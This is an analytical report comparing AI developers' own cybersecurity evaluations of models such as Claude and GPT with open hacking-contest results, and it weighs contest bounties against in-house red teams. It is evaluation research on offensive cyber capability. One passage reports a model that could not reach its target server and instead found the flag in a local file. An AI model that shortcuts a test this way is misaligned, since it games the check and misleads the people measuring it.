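Assessing premise 4 requires comparing the result with what a developer reported for the same model on similar work. Neither DARPA nor Zhang and colleagues make this comparison. It would be hard to make because most of the systems used models from two or more companies alongside fuzzers, so no score measures a single model. A developer's result on CTF challenges wouldn't be comparable either, since finding a flag is a different task from repairing Wireshark. Meta's memory corruption test, used on GPT-4 Turbo in 2024, did require a crash, but in short generated programs.

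The baselines are the closest thing to a single-model result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, running in an off-the-shelf coding agent, correctly patched 33 flaws when given the crash, and Zhang and colleagues spent about $120 on those runs. If Anthropic had published a much lower figure for the same model on the same kind of repair, the difference would be an elicitation gap in defence.

The contest shows that a total score can be a poor measure of what a model contributed. Seven AI systems found 86% of the 63 flaws, but conventional fuzzing could find more than half of the 63 without language models. Lacrosse scored 9.6 points because one machine lacked memory, so its score doesn't show that its models were useless. Zhang and colleagues say they can't tell whether a low score reflects a real limit or an outage. They treat a high score as somewhat more informative, since a system can't earn points by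 accident for a week.

### After the final

All seven teams agreed to publish their systems as open-source software. Four did so on the day of the results, and DARPA and ARPA-H offered a further $1.4 million in prizes to teams that built the technology into software for critical infrastructure. Zhang and colleagues write that adoption has been difficult because the systems are designed for a cluster of cloud machines and a budget of hundreds of dollars per challenge, while a volunteer who maintains an open-source library may have one computer and no budget. Georgia Tech's OSS-CRS project is trying to give the systems a common interface, so that developers can combine them and researchers can test their parts under equal conditions.

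The contest's organizers have also been privately reporting the flaws they hadn't planted to the maintainers of the affected projects, and were still doing so when Zhang and colleagues wrote their study in 2026. Zhang and colleagues left out the details of those flaws so that attackers couldn't use them before they were fixed.

The models have improved faster than the systems that use them. Zhang and colleagues cite Claude Mythos Preview's flaw-finding results from early 2026 and expect stronger models to let the next generation of systems drop many of their components. They still expect conventional tools to be useful, because a crash triggered by a fuzzer is evidence that a model can't make up.

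## Developers' own cyber evaluations set beside contest results

DARPA's final could not test premise 4, that the developer's published evaluation of the same model showed less capability on comparable tasks. Without that gap, there is no difference for better elicitation to explain. A few open contests come closer to testing the premise. In 2025 Anthropic entered Claude in contests and also published a system card for what was probably the same model, and some later entrants named the models they ran.

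### What a fair comparison needs

When a developer's own evaluation is compared with a contest result, both should come from the same version of the model, on challenges in the same categories and of similar difficulty. Readers also need to know which tools the model had, how many attempts it got, what they cost and how much people helped.

Difficulty labels are hard to compare even within one company, and contest organisers may define "easy" differently again. Anthropic rates its challenges from 0 to 10 on a scale called SOLVE and labels everything below 4 easy. Its system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, estimates that an easy challenge takes a person less than three hours and a medium one three to five. The card for Claude Opus 4.6, a year later, uses the same boundaries on the scale but gives less than an hour and a half for easy and up to four hours for medium. Anthropic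 calls these times very rough.

The number of attempts also changes the published score. Anthropic has published at least three scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Cybench, the public benchmark of professional contest challenges. *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) reports that the model solved about a third of the challenges within five attempts. *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) gives 35.9% for ten attempts, and the system card reports that the model solved 15 of 34 challenges (44%) at least once. A contest team would look about ten points better compared with the lowest figure than with the highest.

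Published scores can rise when the model stays the same. The Opus 4.6 card gives first-attempt scores on Cybench of 0.93 for Opus 4.6 and 0.79 for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. *Section 3*, a summary of Anthropic's later card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives 1.00 and 0.89 for the same two models. Anthropic ran 37 challenges the first time and 35 the second. Even if Opus 4.5 had always failed the two it left out, dropping them would have raised its score only to 0.84, so something else about the test must have changed too. Given this drift, it is best to treat a contest result within about ten points of the published one as a match.

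### Anthropic's seven contests in 2025

Anthropic published all seven of its results, including the two contests in which Claude solved nothing:

| Contest | Solved | Place | Place as share of field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Regional CCDC, qualifier (8 February) | Defence only | 10th of 28 | 36% |
| PicoCTF (7–17 March) | 32 of 41 | 297th of 10,460 | 2.8% |
| AI vs. Humans (14–16 March) | 19 of 20 | 30th of 161 | 19% |
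| Western Regional CCDC, regional (28 March) | Defence only | 6th of 9 | 67% |
| PlaidCTF (4 April) | None | Not given | Not given |
| DEF CON CTF Qualifier (12–14 April) | None | Not given | Not given |
| Airbnb's contest (24–26 June) | 15 of 30 | 39th of about 180 | 22% |

Anthropic summarizes the results as "often placing in the top 25% of competitors", which is true of three of the seven contests. At PicoCTF, only 6,533 teams solved at least one challenge, and 297th place is in the top 4.5% of those teams.

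Claude's entry in PicoCTF was unplanned. Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* reports that Keane Lucas, of Anthropic's red team (staff who attack the company's own systems and models to find weaknesses), was in a hotel when he noticed that the contest had started. He pasted the first challenge into the ordinary Claude chat window, and Claude solved it after he downloaded a tool it needed. Anthropic says Claude did far better when it had a Kali Linux machine, where it could run a program, read the error and try again without a person pasting the results back. Players usually take the easy challenges first, so Claude was probably solving harder ones faster once it had the machine.

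Anthropic correctly concludes that naive evaluation can underestimate a model, but this does not show that its own evaluation was naive. When the company tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet for its system card, it already gave the model a Kali environment with standard attack tools and several terminal sessions. The improvement at PicoCTF came from replacing a poor contest set-up with one closer to the one Anthropic used in-house.

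At AI vs. Humans, several copies of Claude worked on different challenges in parallel, without human steering, while the researcher moved house. Axios reports that in a contest of 20 challenges, which must be this one, Claude solved 11 in the first ten minutes and five more in the next ten. According to Anthropic, it kept pace with the fastest human team for about 17 minutes. Claude started late, by "a few minutes" according to Axios and 32 minutes according to Anthropic. Anthropic's figure is better because the company replotted the results from its own timings. Palisade's 30th-place entry, FCT, appears to be Claude, but this is inferred from the matching rank, score and type of company.

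Airbnb's contest shows that an early rank can be misleading. Claude solved 13 of the 30 challenges in the first hour and ranked fourth, but it solved only two more in the next two days and finished 39th as human competitors overtook it.

Claude failed every PlaidCTF challenge despite many attempts, but so did about 70% of the teams that entered. After that result, Anthropic did not expect Claude to do well in the DEF CON qualifier, and it didn't. Elite contests are so hard that their results can't distinguish a model that is nearly good enough from one that is nowhere close.

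A system card's list of attack challenges includes nothing like the two defence contests. At the qualifier, the organisers' hackers went easier on Claude than on the students, and the researchers had accidentally given it an outdated version of its command-line tool. Claude summarised its progress to save space, and after hours of this it drifted into philosophical musing and stopped working. For the regional contest seven weeks later, Anthropic improved the tools and assigned separate agents to jobs such as securing machines and responding to break-ins. Claude still came sixth of nine, although, unlike the students, it did not have to defend physical equipment such as security cameras.

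Axios reports that Claude's success surprised Anthropic's own red team. The team's tests may have missed something. But in-house tests don't rank a model against thousands of people, so the team could also have known how many challenges Claude could solve and still been surprised by how few people solved more. The team may also have been surprised by how little effort the result took. On 19 March 2025, two days after PicoCTF ended, Anthropic said publicly that Claude had reached the level of an undergraduate in CTF exercises. Claude's top 3% finish in PicoCTF, which is aimed at high-school students, is about what a reader of that statement would have expected.

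### The Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card

In its account of the contests, Anthropic calls the model only "Claude", without giving a version. Axios reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the company's most advanced available model when Lucas entered a few more contests after PicoCTF, so it probably competed in the March and April events. Anthropic released that model in February, after that month's qualifier. By Airbnb's contest in June, Anthropic had also released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

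For the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card, Anthropic and outside partners wrote most of the challenges and aimed to make them substantially harder than public ones. The model got up to 30 attempts on most challenges, and a challenge counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. Anthropic tested both the public version and a "helpful-only" version without the safety measures that might make it refuse.

| Category | Easy | Medium |
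|---|---|---|
| Web | 6 of 7 | 1 of 1 |
| Cryptography | 1 of 1 | 2 of 3 |
| Binary exploitation | 5 of 11 | 0 of 2 |
| Reverse engineering | 0 of 1 | 0 of 3 |
| Attacks across several machines | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Large simulated networks, with a special harness | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 |
| Total | 13 of 23 | 4 of 13 |

These scores can also be too high. In one binary exploitation challenge, Claude could not reach the server it was supposed to attack, so it searched the local machine and found the flag in a file. A contest that kept the flag on its own server would have prevented this.

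The AI vs. Humans contest used only cryptography and reverse engineering challenges. Claude solved 19 of the contest's 20, but only 3 of the card's 8 in those categories, with up to 30 attempts at each of the 8. The contrast is greatest in reverse engineering. Anthropic writes in the card that the model's abilities there were "severely limited" and extended only to the most basic operations, such as searching a file for readable text. Yet Claude missed at most one reverse engineering challenge in the contest, since it failed only one overall. Palisade's entry, which ran Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, also solved 19.

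Differences in difficulty probably explain most of this. Three of the card's four reverse engineering challenges were medium, meaning three to five hours of human work, and Anthropic writes that solving them required finding and exploiting a flaw in the decompiled program. A typical contest challenge requires only working out what the program does and recovering the flag. Claude solved 16 of the contest's challenges in about 20 minutes, and the fastest human team was about as quick for most of that time, so few of those 16 can have been three-hour problems. Bad luck is unlikely to explain the zero, because a model that succeeds on one try in ten would almost certainly solve a challenge at least once in 30 tries.

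The contest therefore contradicts the description, which generalised from four challenges, but not the card's numbers. Anyone who relied on that description would have expected Claude to do badly in the contest. This mismatch is the best support for premise 4 in Anthropic's record. Anthropic worded the point more carefully on 19 March, writing that Claude struggled with reverse engineering programs "to find hidden vulnerabilities", which is compatible with solving ordinary contest challenges.

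PicoCTF has a closer published counterpart in InterCode-CTF, which consists of old picoCTF challenges. Anthropic reports that Claude went from solving less than a quarter of them to nearly all in under a year. Anthropic also wrote extra challenges to check that the improvement wasn't due to memorisation. In the live contest, Claude solved 32 of 41 challenges (78%). That is about what one would expect from the published result, since the live set ranged up to expert level.

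### Entries with a known model

The table below shows contest entries alongside the developer's own evaluation results for the same model. The model shown for the Anthropic entries of March and April 2025 is the one probably used. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* lists the models that finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge used most.

| Contest and date | Model | Contest result | Developer's published result | Verdict |
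|---|---|---|---|---|
| PicoCTF, March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, probably | 32 of 41 | Nearly all of InterCode-CTF | Matched |
| AI vs. Humans, March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, probably | 19 of 20 | Cryptography 3 of 4, reverse engineering 0 of 4 | Exceeded the description; scores not comparable |
| PlaidCTF and DEF CON qualifier, April 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, probably | None | Medium 4 of 13; hard challenges not run | Matched |
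| AI vs. Humans, March 2025 (React&Plan) | o1-preview and GPT-4o, possibly | 14 of 20 | o1-preview: 50% of high-school, 25% of collegiate and 16% of professional challenges | Not comparable |
| Five live contests, 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5% | Cybench 14 of 34 | Fell short |
| AI Cyber Challenge final, August 2025 | GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and others | 54 of 63 flaws found by seven systems | CTF scores | Not comparable |
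| Florida State University, November 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | First of 22, 26 solves | Cybench 76.5% in ten attempts | Not comparable |
| On-site study, published February 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12 of 17 and 11 of 17 | Cybench 60% in one attempt, 76.5% in ten | Matched |
| BSidesSF 2026, solo player | Claude Opus 4.6 | Almost everything | Cybench 93% in one attempt, 100% in 30 | Matched |
| BSidesSF 2026, winners | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 mini and others | Everything | Separate scores for single models | Not comparable |

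The campus contest that Tang and colleagues studied is the cleanest test. The model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, no write-ups of the 17 challenges existed, and each agent got up to three attempts per challenge. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 4.5 solved 60% of its Cybench set on the first attempt and 76.5% given ten attempts. On challenges of similar difficulty, an agent with three attempts should solve 10 to 13 of 17. The proprietary security agent solved 12 and Claude Code solved 11. Anthropic's figures predicted the outcome well, although the difficulty match is approximate and, with only 17 challenges, chance alone could move the count by two in either direction.

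With the same model, the NYU and Cybench agents solved only seven and three challenges, respectively. Someone who saw only those two entries would have concluded that Sonnet 4.5 was far weaker than Anthropic claimed. Outside teams can also fail to draw out a model's full ability, and a team with a weak harness presumably has less reason to publicise its result than one that did well.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet also scored lower in live contests than in Anthropic's own evaluation. It solved about 5% of the challenges in Lee and colleagues' five contests. In the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card, Anthropic reports that the upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 14 of 34 Cybench challenges (41%) at least once. The live contests may have been harder, the model versions may have differed, and old challenges can leak into training data.

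Anthropic's tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on its own challenges predict failure at PlaidCTF and the DEF CON qualifier. The model had so little success on the medium challenges that Anthropic did not run the hardest ones, and elite contests consist largely of hard challenges. The model's 44% score on Cybench might suggest that it would solve something in a professional contest, which would make zero a shortfall. But Anthropic writes that it did not rely on Cybench to judge the danger, so its own challenges are the better comparison.

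Airbnb's contest is missing from the table because it is uncertain which Claude model played. If it was Claude Opus 4 or Claude Sonnet 4, the result can be compared with published scores. *From Scripts to Strategy*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that Opus 4 solved 31 of 48 challenges (65%) and Sonnet 4 solved 25 (52%). Claude's 15 of 30 at Airbnb would then be close to Sonnet 4's rate and below Opus 4's. Irregular was called Pattern Labs when it tested both models for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025) says the main weakness Pattern Labs found was trouble keeping to long plans when something unexpected got in the way. That weakness could explain why Claude solved 13 of the Airbnb challenges in an hour and only two more in the next two days.

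### OpenAI's models of early 2025

OpenAI's system cards from this period report CTF results at three levels. For the *o3-mini system card*, OpenAI picked more than a hundred challenges from past contests. The collegiate and professional challenges had to require at least two steps of exploitation and more than copying a textbook example. The model had a Kali Linux machine, 12 attempts per challenge and up to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt.

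| Model | High school | Collegiate | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 50% | 25% | 16% |
| o1 | 46% | 13% | 13% |
| o3-mini | 61% | 21% | 21% |

The first two rows come from OpenAI's system card for o1. o1 scored below the preview version it replaced, so scores in these cards depend on more than how advanced the model is. OpenAI warns that it ran the older models on slightly older versions of the challenges.

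No well-documented contest entry ran on one of these models alone. The closest is Palisade's React&Plan, which ran on o1-preview and GPT-4o in the InterCode-CTF work but may have used other models at AI vs. Humans. Palisade reached 95% on InterCode-CTF's high-school challenges in five attempts, while OpenAI reports 50% for o1-preview on its own high-school set in 12 attempts. If the two sets were equally hard, this would be a very large elicitation gap, but nobody has run both harnesses on the same set. OpenAI also writes that it did not use the high-school challenges in any of its risk evaluations, so a gap there would not have changed its risk rating.

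### BSidesSF 2026

By the spring of 2026, comparisons had a different problem, because scores on both developers' evaluations and contests had reached the top of the scale. Include Security's player ran Claude Opus 4.6 at the BSidesSF contest and solved almost every challenge. The only challenges that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex agent couldn't solve were a few that required searching for public information about a person or place.

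Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 solved 45 of 49 challenges, with 30 attempts at each: 13 of 13 in web, 16 of 18 in cryptography, 5 of 7 in binary exploitation, 6 of 6 in reverse engineering and 5 of 5 in networks. However, the same system card lists four network challenges, not five. A year earlier, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved none of the four reverse engineering challenges, though the set has changed since.

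The contest results exceeded the card's only in binary exploitation, if anywhere. In that category, the player mentions tough challenges that would probably have gone unsolved the year before. Anthropic's set included two hard challenges, while Include Security rates the BSidesSF challenges as easy to medium. The match between the two results is weak evidence about elicitation, because when a model solves nearly every challenge, a good harness and an excellent one score about the same.

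Sperisen and colleagues at RAND got a similar result outside any contest. In an earlier RAND study, people with AI tools almost never solved the harder challenges in a CTF set. When the researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code with Sonnet and Opus 4.6, it solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained almost no hacking knowledge.

The BSidesSF winners ran several models side by side, including GPT-5.4 mini and Opus 4.6. The agents shared discoveries, so a flag that GPT-5.4 mini submitted might have depended on something Opus 4.6 found. Solve counts for each model, even if published, would therefore not measure what each could do alone. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking covers a larger model, so its results can't be used in place of figures for GPT-5.4 mini.

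### Saturated suites and harder tests

With 30 attempts, Opus 4.6 solved every Cybench challenge that Anthropic ran, and Anthropic declared the benchmark saturated. According to *Section 3*, Claude Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges on the first attempt. OpenAI has stopped reporting results on high-school and collegiate challenges and now reports only professional ones.

On a benchmark like this, an outsider's harness could add at most seven points to a first-attempt score of 93%, which is less than the ten-point rise in Opus 4.5's score from one Anthropic card to the next. It could also easily score lower than the developer's own. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that on Cybench a higher spending limit still produced clear gains for Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek v4 Flash, while GPT-5.5 made most of its successful solves under the lower limit. A contest team that spends little could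 therefore get much less from some models than their developers did.

Developers now rely on harder tests, which the models still often fail. OpenAI's cyber range is a simulated network in which the model has to plan an attack and chain several exploits. GPT-5.4 Thinking passed 11 of 15 scenarios (73%), one fewer than the earlier GPT-5.3-Codex. It failed one scenario that required it to avoid triggering security software and another that required it to forge a certificate and redirect network traffic. A model passes a scenario if it succeeds in just one of 16 trials, but the results are still noisy. The older GPT-5.2-Codex passed a scenario called Leaked Token that both newer models failed.

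Irregular tested a near-final version of GPT-5.4 Thinking for OpenAI, with up to 1,000 turns per challenge and techniques meant to maximise its performance. The model's average success rate was 88% in simulated network attacks, 73% in finding and exploiting flaws, and 48% in evading detection. It solved five of 11 long scenarios at least once but succeeded in only 11% of attempts on average.

In principle, outsiders could beat these figures by a wide margin, but open contests seldom contain such tasks. A jeopardy challenge has no security team watching for intruders and rarely more than one machine, and contests like CCDC test defence. Contests therefore resemble only the developers' tests that have little room left for improvement.

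Elite contests are an exception because they can be harder than anything in a saturated suite. Anthropic writes that Opus 4.6 failed many of the hardest tasks in the company's own red-teaming, but the CTF scores show only that the model solved 45 of 49 challenges. If an unattended agent solved most of a DEF CON qualifier, there would be no comparable published score from the developer. The result would show that the developer's challenges were too easy, a lack of coverage that Apollo Research calls an evals gap and that better prompts on the old challenges would not reveal.

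Access to models has also shifted the advantage towards developers. According to *Section 3*, Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to trusted cyber defenders and plans to block most high-risk requests in future public models with strong cyber skills, even those that could have a legitimate purpose. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes it as significantly less capable at cyber tasks than Mythos 5. An ordinary contest team using a public model therefore has a weaker or more restricted model than the best one the developer has tested.

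### Declared risk levels

OpenAI assigns its models cyber risk levels under its Preparedness Framework. It rated o3-mini Low in early 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (5 February 2026) announced the first launch that the company treated as High. By May, OpenAI was treating even a model from its quick-response line as High (*GPT-5.5 Instant System Card*, 2026). On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at Critical, the highest level.

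OpenAI defines High cyber capability as removing the existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations. A model could do that by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. A good contest result is weak evidence that a model meets this definition. OpenAI writes that CTF evaluations "only test pre-scripted attack paths and isolated technical skills".

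When OpenAI rated o3-mini Low, evidence that the model could solve far more than 21% of professional challenges would have cast doubt on the rating. If a model is already rated Critical, no contest result could show that the rating is too low. A contest could still matter for a smaller or cheaper model that the developer had rated lower.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards that more dangerous models need, had no formal threshold for cyber capabilities when the company released Opus 4.6. Anthropic wrote that these capabilities needed ongoing assessment instead, and that it was adding misuse detectors and might block malicious traffic in real time. Outsiders therefore cannot show that a model crossed a threshold unnoticed. They would have to argue that the safeguards were too weak for what the model could do, which is harder to settle with a score.

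Outside testers now do some of the work that Petrov and Volkov wanted contests to do. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had a week to test Opus 4.6 before its release, ran it on hundreds of challenges and found new flaws in real software. The UK's AI Security Institute also tested the model before release and later found that Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks.

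### The developers' reply

Developers can reply that they never claimed to have measured their models' maximum performance. OpenAI writes in the o3-mini card that its results probably represent lower bounds, because more scaffolding or better elicitation could substantially raise performance. Anthropic uses the same phrase about its results on web, cryptography and binary exploitation challenges.

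The warning is honest, but OpenAI repeats it almost word for word after its biology and nuclear results, so readers can't tell from it whether the hacking score is five points too low or fifty. Anthropic's practice of running challenges 30 times is more informative because it removes one common source of underestimation and lets outsiders compare their own number of attempts with Anthropic's.

Developers also say they set thresholds with a margin, so that a model triggers precautions before it is dangerous. The clearest example is GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI wrote that it could not be certain the model had High capabilities, but it applied the safeguards anyway because the model had reached the warning score on all three of its main tests. Slightly underestimating such a model's capabilities would not change its level.

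Claude 3.7 Sonnet came closer to triggering harder tests. Anthropic planned to run its hard challenges if the model solved medium ones in three categories, which had to include binary exploitation and attacks across several machines, or if experts judged that the model would greatly help unskilled attackers. The model solved medium challenges in web and cryptography but none of the four in the two required categories. Solving one in each of those would have triggered the hard challenges. A better harness might have made that possible, though the immediate consequence would have been more testing, not a delayed release.

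Anthropic's biology tests in the same card had a clearer margin. On one long virology task, Anthropic treated a score below 50% as ruling out the dangerous level, a score above 80% as pointing to it, and anything in between as requiring more investigation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.7%, and Anthropic reported that the result was inconclusive. The cyber challenges had no such middle range, so a reader could not tell how much better an outside team would have to do before Anthropic's conclusion changed.

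## Open contests and in-house red teams as ways to find capability

A developer that calls its scores lower bounds doesn't say how much better other teams could get the same model to perform. Petrov and Volkov propose finding out through elicitation bounties, which are prizes for the outside teams that get the best performance from AI on a set of tasks. The idea depends on premise 5, because outside teams would have little to find if weak elicitation weren't what keeps published scores low.

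Petrov and Volkov's main argument is that one bad decision about an agent's tools, running time or prompt lowers every score a single team reports. Teams that work separately are less likely to make the same bad decision, and the sponsor needs only one of them to do well. Petrov and Volkov also think the method is cheap. The prize pool was $7,500, and the people who entered the same contests supplied human solve rates and times as a by-product. Organisers already run hundreds of CTFs a year, so modest funding for prizes and coordination could establish AI tracks, which might then need little or no further money. AI companies could use the results to check their internal evaluations.

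Part of the benefit of running many entries can be measured by counting the challenges that the best single entry missed but at least one other entry solved. A sponsor who ran only the best entry would not have found these solutions. Running several entries also protects the sponsor against picking a bad one, since nobody knows beforehand which will be best.

### The agents of March 2025

In AI vs. Humans, the AI teams solved 19 challenges between them (U), and the best single team also solved 19 (B). Hack The Box writes that the AI teams together missed only one challenge, so the four agents with 19 solves in Palisade's table must all have solved the same 19. A sponsor could have used any one of the four to learn which challenges AI could solve.

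Development time made almost no difference to the number of solves. CAI, on which Alias Robotics had spent 500 hours, placed 20th, and Palisade's Claude Code, with little more than a prompt, placed 21st. Imperturbable's developer also reached 19 solves after 17 hours, spent mostly on adjusting prompts for Claude Code and EnIGMA.

The entries were also less independent than their number suggests. Palisade and Imperturbable both used Claude Code, and FCT was almost certainly Anthropic's own entry. CAI used Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the practice runs that encouraged Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues to enter, but they don't name the model it used in the contest. All four agents with 19 solves may therefore have relied on Claude.

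Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also tested seven models in the same minimal agent to separate the effect of the model from that of the harness. The agent had one system prompt and one tool for running Linux commands, and each model got one attempt at each of 23 challenges.

| Model | Solved, of 23 | Model charges |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19 | $4.96 |
| o3-mini | 14 | $0.43 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13 | $0.09 |
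| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13 | $0 |
| GPT-4o | 11 | $0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 10 | $0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 8 | $0 |

With the harness fixed, changing the model changed the result by up to 11 solves. Claude solved most of the set with almost no scaffolding. Some of the solutions may have been in the training data, because the challenges came from a collection that includes public platforms, and with one try per challenge, luck may have affected the results. Still, the experiment fits the simpler explanation of AI vs. Humans, that a strong model was given easy tasks.

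Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues instead argue from their model tests that some AI companies may be playing down what their models can do in cybersecurity. That would be a reason to distrust in-house results altogether, but the tests don't establish it. The researchers chose their own challenges rather than using the companies', and a company could honestly report a low score on harder challenges for a model that scored high on the researchers' challenges.

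Petrov and Volkov write that the agents' results exceeded their expectations and highlight "the power of crowdsourcing". They had based those expectations on React&Plan, the Palisade agent they used to set the difficulty. Their mistake in a sense supports their warning about relying on one team's assumptions. But their own entry matched the best of the crowd, so trying a second agent in-house would have corrected the mistake without a contest.

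Cyber Apocalypse, held a week later, had a wider range of tasks, so a better harness could make more difference. CAI solved four times as many challenges as Palisade's Claude Code, whose harness couldn't connect to outside machines, so the 500 hours probably did help. It's unclear how much they helped, since Palisade might have fixed that one defect in a few days. The campus contest studied by Tang and colleagues is better evidence of how much harness work helps, because its four harnesses ran the same Claude model. The best two only matched Anthropic's published scores, and the other two fell far short.

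In that comparison, the advantage of several teams was insurance against a bad harness. None of them found much that the developer had missed.

The student contest at CSAW is the one clear case where a crowd solved more challenges than its best team. The best team in the 2025 standard track solved 9 of 16 challenges, while the 22 teams with valid work together solved 13, according to the table of solves published by Xi and colleagues. U − B was therefore 4. Most of those teams had people steering the model, so the gain may come from differences in what the students knew.

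### Who entered, and what they were paid

Petrov and Volkov published a record of how they recruited for AI vs. Humans:

| Group | Invited | Accepted | Came uninvited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-ups selling AI hacking tools | 9 | 0 | 1 (CAI) |
| Researchers | 3 | 1 (Cyagent) | 0 |
| Frontier AI companies | 2 | 1 (FCT) | 0 |
| Individuals | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Fourteen invitations brought in two teams, and four more joined on their own. Most of the invited start-ups didn't answer. One of the three individual entrants doesn't appear in the standings, so Palisade's results include only five outside teams. Only Alias Robotics returned for Cyber Apocalypse, and an open call that attracts one outside team can't produce many independent designs.

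The small prize probably explains some of this. CAI won $750 for finishing first among the AI teams, or $1.50 for each hour that Alias Robotics had spent on it. The whole $7,500 pool would have come to $15 an hour. The company promotes CAI as a tool for security testing, so it had other reasons to build it, and the prize paid it to show what it already had. A bounty of this size can reveal elicitation that somebody else has funded, but it can't pay for much new work. It is also unclear which contests the pool covered. Petrov and Volkov spread it over both contests in their abstract but describe it in their main text as the pool for AI vs. Humans. If the main text is right, the AI teams at Cyber Apocalypse may have had no separate prize.

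A company that sells hacking agents also takes a risk by entering. Winning adds one more line to its advertising, but finishing behind an off-the-shelf coding agent would be embarrassing. Bug bounty platforms are a safer way to show off, because they publicise successes and nobody sees the targets on which an agent found nothing. Axios reports that XBOW's system reached the top of the leaderboard at HackerOne, the best known of these platforms. Metz's *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI* reports that the security firm Tenzai won a three-month contest there.

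Recruiting AI teams became easier once agents were common. NeuroGrid, held eight months after AI vs. Humans, had 120 active AI teams. Veria Labs, a security start-up, won BSidesSF 2026. Its *CTF Agent* describes a program that its developers "built in a weekend", which solved all 52 challenges and won $1,500. The firm's founders come from the team that CTFtime ranked first in the United States in 2024 and 2025, and the same page advertises its agents to large companies. So Petrov and Volkov were partly right that AI entries would come without much funding. But the new entrants mostly play to win, and they can win without publishing logs, excluding human help or saying which model solved each challenge. A bounty could pay only teams that do all three.

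Strict conditions put teams off, however. In 2023, when CSAW's contest let people steer the model, 8 of 17 teams submitted valid work. In 2024, when the contest was for agents, 42 teams signed up but only 5 submitted valid work. The 2025 expert track, which required full autonomy, attracted two teams. Beginners did much better with help. All 18 teams in CSAW's in-class track submitted an agent after five weeks of demonstrations and tutorials, though the organisers knew ChatGPT could solve the track's five challenges.

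### What in-house teams can do that contestants can't

The strongest argument for in-house red teams is that they can test a model before release. The developer can also remove the model's tendency to refuse. Contestants normally get the model when everyone else does, if they get it at all, so any additional capability they find is already available to attackers.

In-house red teams can run a challenge thirty times and calculate a success rate, while a contest gives each entrant one weekend. They have complete logs, so they can exclude a solve in which the model found the flag in a misplaced file. They can also choose tasks near the capability level that would trigger new safeguards, whereas contest organisers have to choose tasks that people will enjoy.

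Knowing the model well should also help testers find its capabilities, and attacks on networks are the best example. In March 2025 Anthropic wrote that Claude had trouble with reconnaissance and exploitation in a network, "at least without a little help". It had been running experiments with experts at Carnegie Mellon University on simulated networks of about 50 machines. By June, Anthropic was reporting that general-purpose models with a new toolkit could carry out multistage attacks on networks of dozens of machines. It also said that customised tools let Claude reproduce, in simulation, one of the costliest cyberattacks in history. According to the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that model succeeded against several machines only with a special harness.

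No contest team has a comparable finding, mainly because open contests rarely include such networks. The toolkit does some of the attacker's work, so both the toolkit and the model contributed to the success. A developer and its university partners did this elicitation, which is the kind premise 5 describes.

In-house work has also failed in ordinary ways. The Claude 3.7 Sonnet card based a general description of the model on four reverse engineering challenges, and a contest contradicted that description within weeks. Anthropic's chart of Claude's progress on CTF categories, published the same March, shows the model's results without extended thinking, a setting that lets the model reason at length before acting. Readers who took the chart as a measure of the model's best performance would have been misled, though the caption mentions the setting.

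Anthropic's contest entries had similar problems, such as the late start in one contest and the outdated tool in another. Its staff wondered afterwards whether one agent per challenge would have been faster. People who know a model well can still set it up carelessly, especially when the contest is a side project.

The other weakness of in-house testing is that the company decides what to publish. Anyone can look up a contest scoreboard, even when the result embarrasses the developer. 0ca's complete records from NeuroGrid, which include every command and failed attempt, are more detailed than a typical system card. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues suspect that companies understate their models' abilities, and readers can't confirm or rule that out from the companies' own documents.

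### What a finding costs

Few people record the full cost of getting a result out of a model, and the table lists the figures that exist. Where the source gives only working hours, the dollar amounts are based on €45 ($48.54) an hour, the rate Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues assume for a human expert.

| Effort | Recorded cost | Result | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prizes for AI vs. Humans | $7,500 | Best agents solved 19 of 20 | Time of entrants and organisers |
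| CAI's harness | 500 hours, about $24,300 | 19 of 20, later 20 of 62 | Model charges |
| Imperturbable's harness | 17 hours, about $830 | 19 of 20 | Model charges |
| Minimal agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $4.96 | 19 of 23 | Staff time |
| Palisade's work on InterCode-CTF | Five weeks | GPT-4o rose from 43 to 79 of 85 | Number of staff, model charges |
| Veria Labs at BSidesSF 2026 | A weekend | 52 of 52 | Model charges, number of staff |

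The prize money understates the contest's full cost because it leaves out the entrants' work. CAI's development alone would have cost more than three times the pool. One person working full time for five weeks would cost about $9,700 at the same rate, so Palisade's in-house project on InterCode-CTF and its contest may have cost similar amounts. The in-house project measured a gap for one model on fixed tasks, which the contest did not do, though it produced human data and a public ranking. Developers seldom publish what their own cyber testing costs, so nobody can say whether a company would save money by running a contest.

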